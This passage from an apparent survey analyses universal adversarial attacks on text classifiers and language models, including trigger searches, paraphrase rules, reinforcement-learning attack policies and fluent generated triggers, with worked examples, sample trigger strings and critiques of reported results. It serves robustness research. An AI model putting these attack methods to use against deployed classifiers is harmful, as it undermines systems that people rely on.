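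| Paraphrase | 77% | 28.1 points | 14.8 points | 24.2 points |
| Yes/no questions | 74% | 16.4 points | 12.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Physical reasoning | 64% | 6.3 points | 5.5 points | 4.7 points |

Every drop in accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/128, so Soor and colleagues probably tested 128 examples per task. The drops on sentiment and paraphrase are too large to be chance, but a drop of 0.8 points amounts to one example. They also report a measure of the model's confidence, but they describe both a rise and a fall in it as success, so accuracy is the more reliable measure.

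The four-token suffix did best on every task, which is odd because longer triggers were generally stronger in the other experiments, and there are many more possible ten-token suffixes than four-token ones. The search probably missed the better long suffixes, perhaps because rounding ten blended tokens introduces more error than rounding four.

Soor and colleagues also compared their method with a version of Wallace and colleagues' search. When the prompts contained no worked examples, that version reduced Qwen2's accuracy by at most three points. With four worked examples per prompt, it reduced accuracy on the paraphrase task by 41 points, slightly more than their own four-token suffix did, but by no more than four points on any other task. However, they describe that version as moving the embeddings and substituting the nearest tokens, and they don't mention testing a shortlist with real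 forward passes. If they left that step out, their baseline was closer to Behjati and colleagues' search, and we can't infer much from the result about how well a full trigger search would work on a language model.

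## Can the search find a rewriting rule or a policy?

A trigger is easy to spot because its words usually have nothing to do with the text that follows. A search can instead look for a rule that produces ordinary English each time, such as replacing "movie" with "film". *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) finds such rules by starting from paraphrases of single texts, using only the model's predictions.

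### From a paraphrase to a rule

The method has five steps:

1. Paraphrase each text that the model gets right, by translating it into Portuguese and French and back into English, and look for versions that change the model's answer. One model that answers questions about pictures gave "pink" for "What color is the tray?" and "green" for "What colour is the tray?"
2. Turn each successful paraphrase into several candidate rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" changes the answer, the candidates include "What → Which", "What color → Which color" and "What + noun → Which + noun".
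3. Discard every rule that keeps the meaning in less than 90% of cases.
4. From the remaining rules, choose a small set that flips many texts without repetition.
5. Show the set to a person, who rejects any rule that still changes the meaning.

Step 2 proposes several versions of each rule because a short rule matches many texts but often produces a bad rewrite. "What → Which" turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", so step 3 removes it. "What color → Which color" is safe but matches few texts. The version with a part of speech is a compromise, since it applies to any question in which a noun follows "what". Every rule changes only the first match in a text.

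To check whether a paraphrase keeps the original sentence's meaning, the method divides the probability the translation models give the paraphrase by the probability they give the original. When a sentence has many good paraphrases, they split the probability among them, so each would score too low without this division. A paraphrase passes if the ratio is at least 0.0008, a threshold Ribeiro and colleagues derived from crowd workers' judgements.

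### Choosing rules that add something new

Suppose that three rules survive the filter and together flip seven reviews, but a developer has time to look at only two of the rules.

| Rule | Reviews it flips | Flips alone | Flips added after "movie → film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie → film | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | – |
| the movie → the film | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0 |
| is → was | 6, 7 | 2 | 2 |

The two rules that flip the most reviews are the two about films, but together they flip only five, because the second flips only reviews that the first already flips. A greedy algorithm avoids this by choosing the best rule, recounting how many new flips each remaining rule would add, and choosing the one that adds the most. It picks "movie → film" and "is → was", which together flip all seven reviews.

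Mathematicians call this a coverage problem, in which a rule covers the texts it flips. The number of covered texts is a submodular function of the set of rules, meaning that a rule never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. But because adding a rule never reduces the number of covered texts, the greedy algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total. It can still miss the optimum. Suppose we can choose two rules, and rule X flips reviews 1 to 4, Y flips 1, 2 and 5, and Z flips 3, 4 and 6. The greedy algorithm starts with X and ends with five reviews, while Y and Z together flip six.

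Ribeiro and colleagues also weight each flip by the similarity score, so a flip counts for less when the rewrite changes the meaning more. If several chosen rules flip the same text, only the highest score counts.

Each rule here acts alone, unlike the letter edits in a coevolved spelling rule, so the predictions it flips can be attributed to that rule. Once the algorithm has tested every candidate, it can choose a set of rules, or replace one that a user rejects, without querying the classifier again.

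### Flip rates on three tasks

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on a model that answers questions about a paragraph, one that answers questions about a picture, and a sentiment classifier. The table lists some of the rules they found and the share of correct answers each rule flipped.

| Task | Rule | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | ? → ?? | 3% |
| Questions about a paragraph | What + verb → So what + verb | 2% |
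| Questions about a picture | What + noun → Which + noun | 3.9% |
| Questions about a picture | color → colour | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | is → was | 4% |
| Film reviews | movie → film | 2% |
| Film reviews | film → movie | 1% |

These rates are far below those of the triggers that Wallace and colleagues found, partly because each rule applies to only some inputs. But a model should not make these errors. Adding a second question mark to "How long is the Rhine?" changed the answer from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000". No question in the picture model's training data began with "which", and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the data contained mostly American spelling.

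The last two rules are opposites, yet both can change the classifier's prediction. In Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, replacing "movie" with "film" changes the prediction from negative to positive, and the reverse replacement does the opposite. The classifier has apparently learned to associate "film" with positive reviews.

### Can people find better rules?

In one experiment, crowd workers had ten attempts to paraphrase a text so that the model's answer changed but the meaning didn't. Three workers tried each of 100 picture questions and 100 reviews, and other workers rated the results. The workers succeeded 34% of the time on picture questions and 25% on reviews. The algorithm's highest-scoring paraphrase did about as well, at 36% and 26%. When workers chose from the algorithm's top five paraphrases instead of writing their own, success rose to 45% and 33%, which suggests that the algorithm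 is better at generating paraphrases than at ranking them.

People found it much harder to devise rules. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules per task, with immediate feedback on how many errors each rule caused. The participants then judged 20 of the algorithm's rules, and the researchers counted at most ten of the accepted rules in the comparison.

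| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers flipped by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers flipped by the algorithm's accepted rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent judging the algorithm's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The algorithm's advantage is large, but it depends on experts checking its rules. The experts accepted 17 of 20 rules for reviews on average and fewer than 9 of 20 for picture questions, although every rule had passed a filter meant to guarantee 90% equivalence. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which turned "What is on the background?" into "What is in the background?" but made other questions nonsensical. Without the experts, a high flip rate on picture questions would have included many whose meaning had changed.

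The 14.2% and 10.9% are also flip rates for a set of rules, so they can't be compared directly with the flip rate of one trigger. If Ribeiro and colleagues counted a text as flipped when any rule in the set flipped it, as their selection formula does, someone using the set would need up to ten queries to find the right rule for each text. No single rule in their published examples flips more than 4%. The algorithm and the experts both chose their rules on the same validation data used to measure the flip rates, so these are results on the search set, although rules as simple as "is → was" have little room to overfit.

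Ribeiro and colleagues then took the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted, four for pictures and 16 for reviews, applied them to the training data, and retrained the models on the original and modified texts together. On validation texts that the rules had modified, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews. On unmodified texts, it went from 44.4% to 45.7% for pictures and from 22.1% to 21.3% for reviews, changes no larger than a different random seed might cause. The repair therefore carries over to new texts, but Ribeiro and colleagues tested it only on the rules used in retraining and didn't run a new search against the repaired models.

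### Which universal rules came first

Li and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their spelling rules showed that universal rules for fooling networks exist. Ribeiro and colleagues had already called their own rules universal in the abstract of a July 2018 paper, so the claim by Li and colleagues was new only for rules built from character edits.

The two kinds of rule also serve different purposes. The spelling rules reached a flip rate about ten times that of the best word rule in the table, but they can leave several misspellings in a text. A word rule makes one change and normally leaves correct English, so a spelling checker won't undo it. Developers can also use a word rule to identify what is wrong, for example that the model can't handle questions that begin with *which*. Knowing that the model fails when *a* follows *il* mostly doesn't help them do this.

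### Learning which edit to make

A fixed rule makes the same edit in every review. Replacing "movie" with "film" may help the attack on a negative review but hurt it on a positive one, and the reverse replacement has the opposite problem. A policy can make either edit, depending on the review.

*Learning to Attack* (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a model that picks an important word and a substitute for it. Maimon and Rokach (2022) made universality the goal in *A Universal Adversarial Policy for Text Classifiers*. They object that adding the same words to different texts makes the texts noticeably unnatural. Their policy instead learns from many texts which synonym replacement to try, choosing among those that earlier attacks on single texts used.

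Maimon and Rokach named the system LUNATC. Its settings include a memory of past attempts and a gradually falling share of random choices, which suggests that it uses deep Q-learning. A deep Q-learning network estimates the value of each possible edit, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward from later edits. An invented example shows why later rewards matter. A classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, and the policy may make two edits. The reward is the fall in that probability, or 1 if the label flips, and the discount factor is 0.9.

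| First edit | Probability after it | Reward now | Best reward from the second edit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny → amusing | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.29 |
| film → movie | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 (label flips) | 0.10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.00 |

A greedy search would choose "amusing" because it lowers the probability more. A well-trained policy would choose "movie" because it has learned from other reviews that this edit often lets a later one flip the prediction.

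The reward in the example comes from XARELLO, a similar system that Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, trained against classifiers of news and factual claims. Its state is the current text and the classifier's original label. The policy can replace the token at any position with one of 20 that BERT suggests, so a 20-token text allows 400 possible edits. One run of the policy's network scores all 400 without querying the classifier, whereas the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues queries the classifier four times to choose one substitution.

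XARELLO's reward does not account for meaning, and Przybyła and colleagues measure similarity only after the attack, so the policy may learn edits that change whether a claim is true. Maimon and Rokach reduce this risk by restricting the edits to synonyms.

### Training texts and queries

Maimon and Rokach trained on between 500 and 50,000 texts. With 500 texts they ran 25,000 attempts, or about 50 per text, and with 50,000 texts they ran 50,000, or one per text. They attacked BERT on film reviews, toxic comments, medical texts and inference pairs, and an LSTM on the first three. They compared the policy with attacks that search each text separately, measuring success rate and "oracle access", the number of times an attack queries the classifier. They conclude that the policy finds adversarial examples on new texts efficiently, and that 500 training texts are enough for it to generalise.

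The small number of texts is encouraging for anyone with little data, but training still takes many queries. If every attempt includes at least one edit that the classifier scores, 25,000 attempts take at least 25,000 queries. A policy that saved 100 queries per text would save that many after 250 texts. The 500 texts may also be a favourable selection, because Maimon and Rokach first run a simple search to choose them.

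XARELLO needs 1,670 to 3,200 training texts, depending on the task. It makes up to five attempts of five edits on each text and goes through the collection 20 times. With 3,200 texts, that is up to 1.6 million queries, 32 times the full budget of Liu and colleagues' universal search on Jev. As training progressed, XARELLO also needed fewer edits to fool the classifiers on held-out texts, most clearly for propaganda detection and fact-checking.

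XARELLO's network stays fixed after training. On a new text, the policy makes the edit with the highest value, checks the classifier's output, and repeats until the label flips or the attempt runs out of edits. If the label hasn't flipped, it restores the original text and tries again, with a penalty on edits it has already made. It may use ten attempts of five edits, five of ten, two of 25 and one of 50, totaling 200 edits and about as many queries. For long texts the limit is five times higher. Przybyła and colleagues report that this still takes fewer queries than the best earlier attacks and changes the texts less.

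### A policy that paraphrases

A policy can also rewrite the whole sentence. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a paraphrasing model to fool classifiers. Two years later, *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (Kassem and Saad, 2024) described its own similar method, TPRL, as the first of its kind.

TPRL starts from FLAN-T5, a language model, and fine-tunes it on 76,857 pairs of paraphrases. The state is then the sentence written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward for a finished paraphrase is

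0.5 × (1 − probability of the correct class) + 0.5 × mutual implication.

Mutual implication is the average of an inference model's probabilities that the paraphrase follows from the original text and that the original text follows from the paraphrase. A further penalty keeps the policy close to the original paraphraser so that it still writes fluent English.

Because the weights are equal, a perfect paraphrase that doesn't affect the classifier scores 0.5 if the classifier was certain, the same as a sentence with the opposite meaning that completely changes the classifier's answer. Kassem and Saad list the single combined reward as a limitation, and they discard paraphrases with a mutual implication score below 0.5.

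Five classifiers averaged between 35% and 42% accuracy across tasks on paraphrases from TPRL's trained policy, compared with between 63% and 90% on those from the same paraphraser without reinforcement learning. The policy clearly learned something about the classifiers' weaknesses from the reward. It did not cause some of the errors, because one task has five grades of sentiment and the classifiers got only 54% to 58% of its original texts right. Human judges found that 72% of a sample of 36 successful paraphrases had kept the original sentiment, compared with 51.5% and 32.2% for two earlier methods of rewriting sentences. The other 28% of the TPRL sample had been counted as successes even though their correct label had changed.

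Kassem and Saad call the policy universal because it generalises to other classifiers. To test this, they generate paraphrases with a policy trained against one classifier, retrain another classifier on them, and measure its accuracy on ordinary film reviews. Accuracy rose in 14 of the 17 combinations they report, by at most 1.8 percentage points. This is weak evidence of transfer, because extra paraphrases can help a classifier even if they never fooled it. On news items, one classifier gained slightly more from the untargeted paraphraser than from TPRL. Counting how often the paraphrases changed the second classifier's predictions before retraining would have tested transfer directly.

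### What stays the same from text to text

Researchers use "universal" in several senses. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of universal attacks that triggers are independent of the input, while Gao and Oates use the word for a single vector shared by all tokens. For rules and policies, it helps to ask what stays fixed and whether the user still needs the classifier.

| Modification | What stays fixed | What depends on the text | Queries per new text |
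|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The words | Nothing | None |
| One word rule | The instruction | Whether it finds a match | None |
| Ten word rules, used one at a time | The instructions | Which one works | Up to ten |
| TPRL | The paraphrasing model | The whole wording | None |
| XARELLO | The network that scores edits | The edits and their number | Up to about 200, more for long texts |

A learned model can also be universal in the strictest sense. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) trains a generator to write a second sentence that an inference classifier will label as following from any first sentence. The generator never reads the first sentence, so its output can't depend on it. It learned to build its sentences around the name "saint-pierre-et-saint-paul", which often produces this label. Although reinforcement learning produced it, the result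 is closer to a trigger than to an editing policy.

XARELLO effectively runs a new search on each text, although past experience guides its repeated attempts. Its success on a text therefore isn't comparable to that of a trigger, which gets one attempt and no feedback. A fairer comparison would let XARELLO's policy make a fixed number of edits without consulting the classifier, and then query the classifier once.

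That test would also help to settle Maimon and Rokach's claim that generalisation from 500 texts shows that universal adversarial patterns exist in language. A policy that queries the classifier after each edit can succeed partly by trial and error, and one that has merely learned to replace opinion words first would generalise too. Przybyła and colleagues include a control, an untrained version of XARELLO with the same edits and number of attempts. Only the margin over such a version is evidence that the policy has learned something that many texts share.

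## How is the modified text kept meaningful?

A search that only counts flipped labels will keep a phrase that turns a good review into a bad one. Researchers add constraints to prevent this, but they don't agree on what the constraints should guarantee. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note that attacks on language models have no shared definition of success, and that even attacks with similar definitions often measure it differently.

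### Four requirements and their tests

A modified text is readable if people can make out its words, and fluent if it is grammatical and sounds natural. It is similar in meaning if it expresses nearly the same content as the original, and label-preserving if its correct class is unchanged. Each requirement has a usual test, but a text can pass that test and still fail another requirement. The table shows an example of each case.

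| Requirement | Usual test | A change that passes | What it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Limit on edited characters | "This film is not good" → "This film is now good" | Meaning and label |
| Fluent | Perplexity under a language model | "The ending is wonderful" → "The ending is terrible" | Meaning and label |
| Similar in meaning | Similarity of sentence embeddings | "Why did he leave?" → "Wherefore did he leave?" | Label, if the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English |
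| Label-preserving | Human judgement | "A sharp script." → "zoning tapping fiennes A sharp script." | Fluency |

The "wherefore" example from Morris and colleagues shows that even a perfect synonym can change the correct label, depending on the task. More often, a substitution changes the meaning but not the correct label. For example, changing "a great cast" to "a great script" leaves the review positive.

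The tests are also imperfect measures of whether the text meets the requirements. An edit limit restricts the number of changes but not where they fall. The coevolved spelling rules allow up to five edits, which are easy to read past when spread over five words but can make a word unrecognisable if they all fall in it.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability of the tokens. If a language model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Because of the averaging, a long text can hide a strange trigger. Suppose three trigger words have a perplexity of 10,000 and the review after them has a perplexity of 50. The whole text has a perplexity of about 100 if the review is 20 words long, but only about 53 if it is 300 words long. It is therefore better to score the trigger by itself.

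To measure how similar the original and modified sentences are in meaning, a neural network turns each into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors gives a similarity score. Scores from one such network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, have a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark. That makes them useful for ranking sentences, but they can still be wrong for many individual pairs.

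Human judgement is the most reliable test if people are asked the right question. Morris and colleagues ask whether the change preserved the meaning. They warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because readers may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. The most direct way to check whether the label still applies is to show people the modified text and ask them to classify it.

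### How far success fell under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms, searching separately for each text. One was the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, and the other was TextFooler, which greedily replaces words, starting with the most important. Human judges rated whether each rewrite preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic search 2.70. One of TextFooler's successful rewrites changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's rewrites and 32% of the genetic search's had more errors than the original.

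Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between sentences, and rejected any rewrite that introduced grammatical errors. They based the two similarity thresholds on human ratings. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT.

| Dataset | Original constraints | Stricter constraints |
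|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Inference, first dataset | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Inference, second dataset | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. On the three review datasets, the average meaning rating rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. Altered short film reviews also became harder to spot. Judges could tell them from real ones 69.2% of the time before the change and 58.8% after it, where guessing would give 50%.

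Most of the original success came from replacements that were not close synonyms. Success rose again to between 53% and 87% when Morris and colleagues removed only the word-similarity threshold, but by less than two points when they removed only the grammar check. The stricter figures probably understate how many texts have a valid adversarial version, because a threshold as high as 0.9 must also exclude some good replacements.

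The experiment also shows how misleading it is to compare attacks with different constraints. On short film reviews, switching from greedy to genetic search raised the success rate by 4 points under the original constraints and by 1.4 points under the stricter ones. Tightening the constraints lowered the success rate by about 80 points with either search method.

These figures don't carry over directly to universal modifications, because a trigger doesn't replace any words and so a word-similarity threshold can't be applied to it. But a trigger can change the meaning of a text just as easily as a bad synonym, so its flip rate needs the same scrutiny.

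### Four ways to build a constraint into a search

The simplest way is to restrict the vocabulary before the search starts. Wallace and colleagues removed every word on a published list of opinion words. This requires no queries, but because it filters words one at a time, it can miss opinions expressed by a phrase. "Walk out early" contains no obvious opinion word, yet at the start of a review it reads as advice not to see the film.

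A search can also generate candidates freely and reject those that fail a test. The test can cover a whole phrase or the whole modified text. Ribeiro and colleagues filtered their paraphrases and rules this way. The main risk is that few candidates survive. Running the test before querying the classifier at least avoids wasting queries on rejected candidates.

A penalty lowers the fitness of bad candidates without excluding them. It gives the search some guidance even when every candidate is far from acceptable, but a candidate that flips enough labels can still have the highest fitness despite a large penalty.

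The fourth way is to search the inputs of a text generator, so that every candidate is a phrase the generator produces. The result can therefore only be as fluent as the generator's output.

### Searching the noise input of a text generator

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used a generator in their NUTS method, aiming for triggers that look more natural than "zoning tapping fiennes". A simple frequency check would catch that trigger because its three words occur only 14 times on average in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of an ordinary review.

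Their generator is an adversarially regularised autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to compress a sentence into a vector and to reconstruct the sentence from it. This one has an additional network that learns to turn random noise into vectors of the same kind. Feeding it a list of random numbers therefore produces a new phrase. Song and colleagues took a version trained on a large collection of text and searched for noise that produces a good trigger:

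1. Draw a noise vector *n*₀ from a normal distribution.
2. Turn the noise into a phrase and put the phrase in front of a batch of texts that share a correct class.
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss for the correct class with respect to the noise, and move the noise in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the noise is now more than 10 units from *n*₀, pull it back to a distance of 10.
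5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 steps.

The gradient can't normally pass through the choice of a word, so the method uses a relaxation similar to Gumbel-softmax, which was described earlier for learning suffixes. The distance limit in step 4 is meant to keep the text fluent. The generator was trained on noise of ordinary size, so the text deteriorates if the search moves too far from that noise. For example, when a step leaves the noise 25 units from *n*₀, the search keeps the direction and shortens the distance to 10.

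Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting triggers by

classifier accuracy + 0.05 × average GPT-2 loss per token,

where lower is better. GPT-2 is a language model, and its loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity. A trigger that leaves accuracy at 0.20 with a loss of 6 scores 0.50. It beats one that leaves accuracy at 0.10 with a loss of 9, which scores 0.55.

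The table shows the results for eight-word triggers on the test data. Song and colleagues also banned opinion words from the film-review triggers. The last column gives the accuracy with an eight-word trigger from Wallace and colleagues' search.

| Task and correct class | No trigger | NUTS trigger | With NUTS | With gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: positive | 89.0% | the accident forced the empty windows shut down | 27.0% | 15.5% |
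| Reviews: negative | 82.6% | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Inference: follows | 89.8% | some black women taking the photo last month | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inference: neutral | 86.5% | the man drowned in hospital and died in | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Inference: contradiction | 79.8% | they are helping for training achievement for a | 26.8% | 23.0% |

Using the generator reduced effectiveness only slightly, by at most 11 percentage points. Its phrases are recognisably English, although several are ungrammatical. Two online grammar checkers found errors in 12.5% and 21.9% of the words in its film-review triggers, compared with 15.6% and 28.1% for gradient search. These percentages are all multiples of 1/32, and two sets of triggers with three, five and eight words contain 32 words in total. One checker therefore probably found four errors against five for gradient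 search, and the other seven against nine.

Human ratings give stronger evidence. Song and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 450 pairs of triggers. Raters found the NUTS trigger more natural in 78% of judgements and the gradient trigger more natural in 11%. When the triggers came before ordinary text, the figures were 61% and 22%. Raters also judged single texts, and called 44% of those with NUTS triggers natural, which is clearly better than the 23% for gradient triggers but still well below the 83% for unmodified texts.

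The raters judged only how natural the texts were, not which label was correct. This is a serious gap for the inference triggers. Suppose the first sentence is "A man plays a guitar" and the second is "A man plays an instrument". The second follows from the first. Adding the trigger to the front of the second sentence makes it also mention women taking a photo last month, which the first sentence doesn't support. "Neutral" is then a reasonable answer, so some of the decisions behind the classifier's zero accuracy may be correct.

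Fluency can make this problem worse, because a reader can dismiss "zoning tapping fiennes" as noise but is more likely to take a natural phrase as part of the text. A fluent trigger therefore also has to be irrelevant to the task. The phrase about the accident and the windows is nearly irrelevant because it gives no opinion of the film, so the drop from 89% to 27% is much better evidence of a real weakness.

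### A similarity goal for fact-checking triggers

Fact-checking has the same difficulty, since one word can make a true claim false. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a similarity goal removed most of a trigger search's effect. Their classifier decides whether the evidence it is given supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They searched for single words to put in front of claims.

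With the classifier's loss as the only goal, eight of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second model, which rates how similar two sentences are on a scale up to 5. It compares the claim with and without the trigger, and its loss is lowest when the rating is 5. The search ranks each possible word by

0.6 × (*e*′ − *e*) · *g* + 0.4 × (*o*′ − *o*) · *h*.

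The first term estimates how the word changes the classifier's loss. The second estimates how it changes the similarity model's loss, using that model's embeddings *o* and gradient *h*. Atanasova and colleagues scaled both losses to between 0 and 1 before weighting them. With equal weights, the search tended to keep its starting token, since few words score better on similarity than one that doesn't change the claim's meaning. Adding the similarity model also raised the average running time from 29 minutes to 169.

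The change was greatest for claims that the evidence supports, when the search sought triggers that would make the classifier predict "refutes". Without a trigger, the classifier's F1 score on these claims was 0.938. The ten best triggers reduced it to an average of 0.060 when the search ignored similarity and 0.702 when the search included it.

Even 0.702 overstates the damage from harmless words. One of the ten triggers is "never", which alone reduces the score to 0.048, so the other nine must average about 0.77. "Never" has a similarity rating of 4.27, slightly below the 4.29 of "nothing", a word the similarity goal was supposed to eliminate. The search still selected "never" because the goal only penalizes low ratings, and the word's effect on the classifier was large enough to outweigh the penalty.

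A hard threshold would have caught "never" but missed other words, such as "only", the strongest trigger of the original search. Its similarity rating is 4.63, the same as the average for the triggers found with the similarity goal, but adding it turns "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" into the false claim "Only Cyprus is a major tourist destination". Perplexity doesn't help either, because the original search's triggers raised the average perplexity of supported claims only from 12.22 to 12.44.

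Atanasova and colleagues also tried to make the text fluent. They trained GPT-2 to take five trigger words and a piece of evidence and write a new claim that contains at least one of the words. They discarded claims that lacked a trigger word or that an inference model gave the wrong label. This makes the attack less universal, because each piece of evidence gets its own claim, although the trigger words stay fixed.

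Two annotators gave the generated claims an average quality of 4.48 out of 5. The classifier's F1 score was 0.866 on ordinary claims, 0.635 on claims built from the similarity-aware triggers, and 0.534 on claims built from the original triggers. But claims written in good English did not always have the intended label. When Atanasova and colleagues compared the intended labels with human labels, the F1 score was only 0.589. One claim that was supposed to contradict its evidence, "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", is grammatical but barely makes sense.

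The human labels were uncertain too. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two annotators' agreement was 0.54 for quality and 0.38 for the label. A third annotator settled the disagreements. A single person's judgement is therefore weak evidence that a modification preserves the label, at least in fact-checking.

### Grammatical triggers that express an opinion

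Arockiaraj and colleagues both rejected words that didn't fit their word-class patterns and penalized perplexity. At each position of a three-word trigger, their search takes the 100 most promising words according to the gradient, discards those that fit no pattern, and keeps the five best partial triggers.

The patterns help make phrases grammatical but not meaningful. For example, "uselessly idiotic teleprompter" fits one of them. More importantly, the patterns allow insults such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A reader who sees that phrase before a favourable review could fairly call the result mixed or negative.

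The simple baselines show that this kind of success proves little. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from the development set, which is 91% before any modification.

| Method | Trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase written by hand | bad bad bad | 38% |
| Frequent words in negative reviews | bad, much, characters | 38% |
| Random sampling | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11% |
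| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 9% |
| Gradient search with patterns and penalty | irredeemably disgusting garbage | 4% |

Even the obvious trigger "bad bad bad" cut accuracy on positive reviews by more than half. Sampling random words and keeping the trigger with the best loss did almost as well as following the gradient, because the vocabulary contains many strongly negative words and almost any three of them will work. The gradient helped more on negative reviews, where gradient search reduced accuracy from 89% to 9%, compared with 20% for random sampling.

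The constrained search surprisingly did better than the unconstrained one, even though a constraint can only remove options. This is probably because the constrained search was more thorough. When Arockiaraj and colleagues ran the gradient search without carrying several partial triggers forward, accuracy fell only to 13%. On negative reviews, however, the constrained search did slightly worse than the unconstrained one, at 12%.

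One of the reviews on which the insult failed to fool the classifier reads "corny, schmaltzy and predictable, but still manages to be kind of heartwarming". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the classifier gives more weight to what comes after a word like "but". If so, it may be treating the insult as an opening criticism, as a human reader would.

Wallace and colleagues' ban on opinion words avoids most of this difficulty. Their trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 29%, lower than "bad bad bad" did, though it contains no criticism of the film. The two experiments used separately trained classifiers, so the exact difference means little. A classifier that reacts so strongly to three irrelevant words is clearly making a mistake, but reacting to "disgusting garbage" may be correct. Arockiaraj and colleagues report no human ratings of the naturalness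 or labels of their triggers.

### Does "nobody" change the correct answer?

Wallace and colleagues did not apply the ban to inference, where their strongest trigger was "nobody". It turns "a man is playing an instrument" into "nobody a man is playing an instrument". This is ungrammatical, so there is no definite answer to whether it follows from "a man is playing a guitar". Readers who ignore the stray word will say it does, while those who take it as a clumsy way of saying that nobody is playing will agree with the classifier that it is a contradiction.

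The drop in accuracy is therefore ambiguous for pairs whose second sentence originally followed from the first. Neutral pairs provide a better test. If the first sentence leaves open whether a claim is true, it also leaves open whether the claim's negation is true, so a neutral pair should stay neutral whether the reader ignores "nobody" or treats it as a negation. A model that no longer labels the pair neutral is wrong on either reading. The word reduced one model's accuracy on neutral pairs from 84.6% to 0.5%, and two other models' accuracy from about 80% to 8.5% and 13.6%.

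Words with no negative meaning also fool the models. With "championship" in front of the second sentence, the same three models got less than 1% of the "follows" pairs right. In searches aimed at "contradiction", Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "mars" reduced accuracy on such pairs from 91% to 0.1%, and "sisters" reduced it to 0.6%. These words hardly make the second sentence contradict the first, though "neutral" is arguably defensible because they add something the first sentence doesn't mention. So the models have a real weakness, but the 99.43% of "follows" pairs that "nobody" turned into contradictions doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

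### Forbidden topic words

Liu and colleagues tried to rule out label changes in advance by giving each task a list of forbidden words related to the subject of the question. For sports news, the list includes "team", "league", "coach" and "season". Some entries are only the beginning of a word, so "comput" blocks both "computer" and "computing". The limit of 32 tokens also keeps a suffix from dominating a long text. They count tokens instead of words so that leaving out spaces doesn't make room for a longer suffix.

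They conclude that the correct answer stays fixed "by construction", because a suffix can neither add nor remove a mention of the subject. This is convincing for long documents. The suffix for court decisions has 11 tokens, while the average decision has 2,163, and a few words about questions and answers at the end can't change whether the case concerns torture.

The argument is weaker for short texts. The questions in one dataset average 15 tokens, and Jev has to decide whether each one asks about a person. The 12-token suffix makes up about 44% of the combined text and includes the words "question: is 'no' actually". The modified text therefore contains something like a second question, which isn't about a person. Most readers would probably still judge the original question, but Jev might reasonably base its answer on both.

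A suffix can also mention a subject that isn't on the list of forbidden subjects. For newsgroup posts, the task is to decide whether the main topic is space or astronomy, and the suffix contains the phrase "Classification is email policy as topic". A reader would presumably dismiss this as clutter in a post of average length (283 tokens), but the main topic might be less obvious in a post of two or three lines.

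The constraints don't aim for fluency. Some suffixes contain stray brackets, random letters and invisible characters that readers would often notice. The modified texts could still keep their original labels, but Liu and colleagues report no human labels for them. A small study would fill this gap, with several people answering Jev's question about each of the 264 modified texts without seeing the originals. The short questions should come first, because 57% of them flipped and the argument from construction is weakest for them.

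## How can one tell whether a search has worked?

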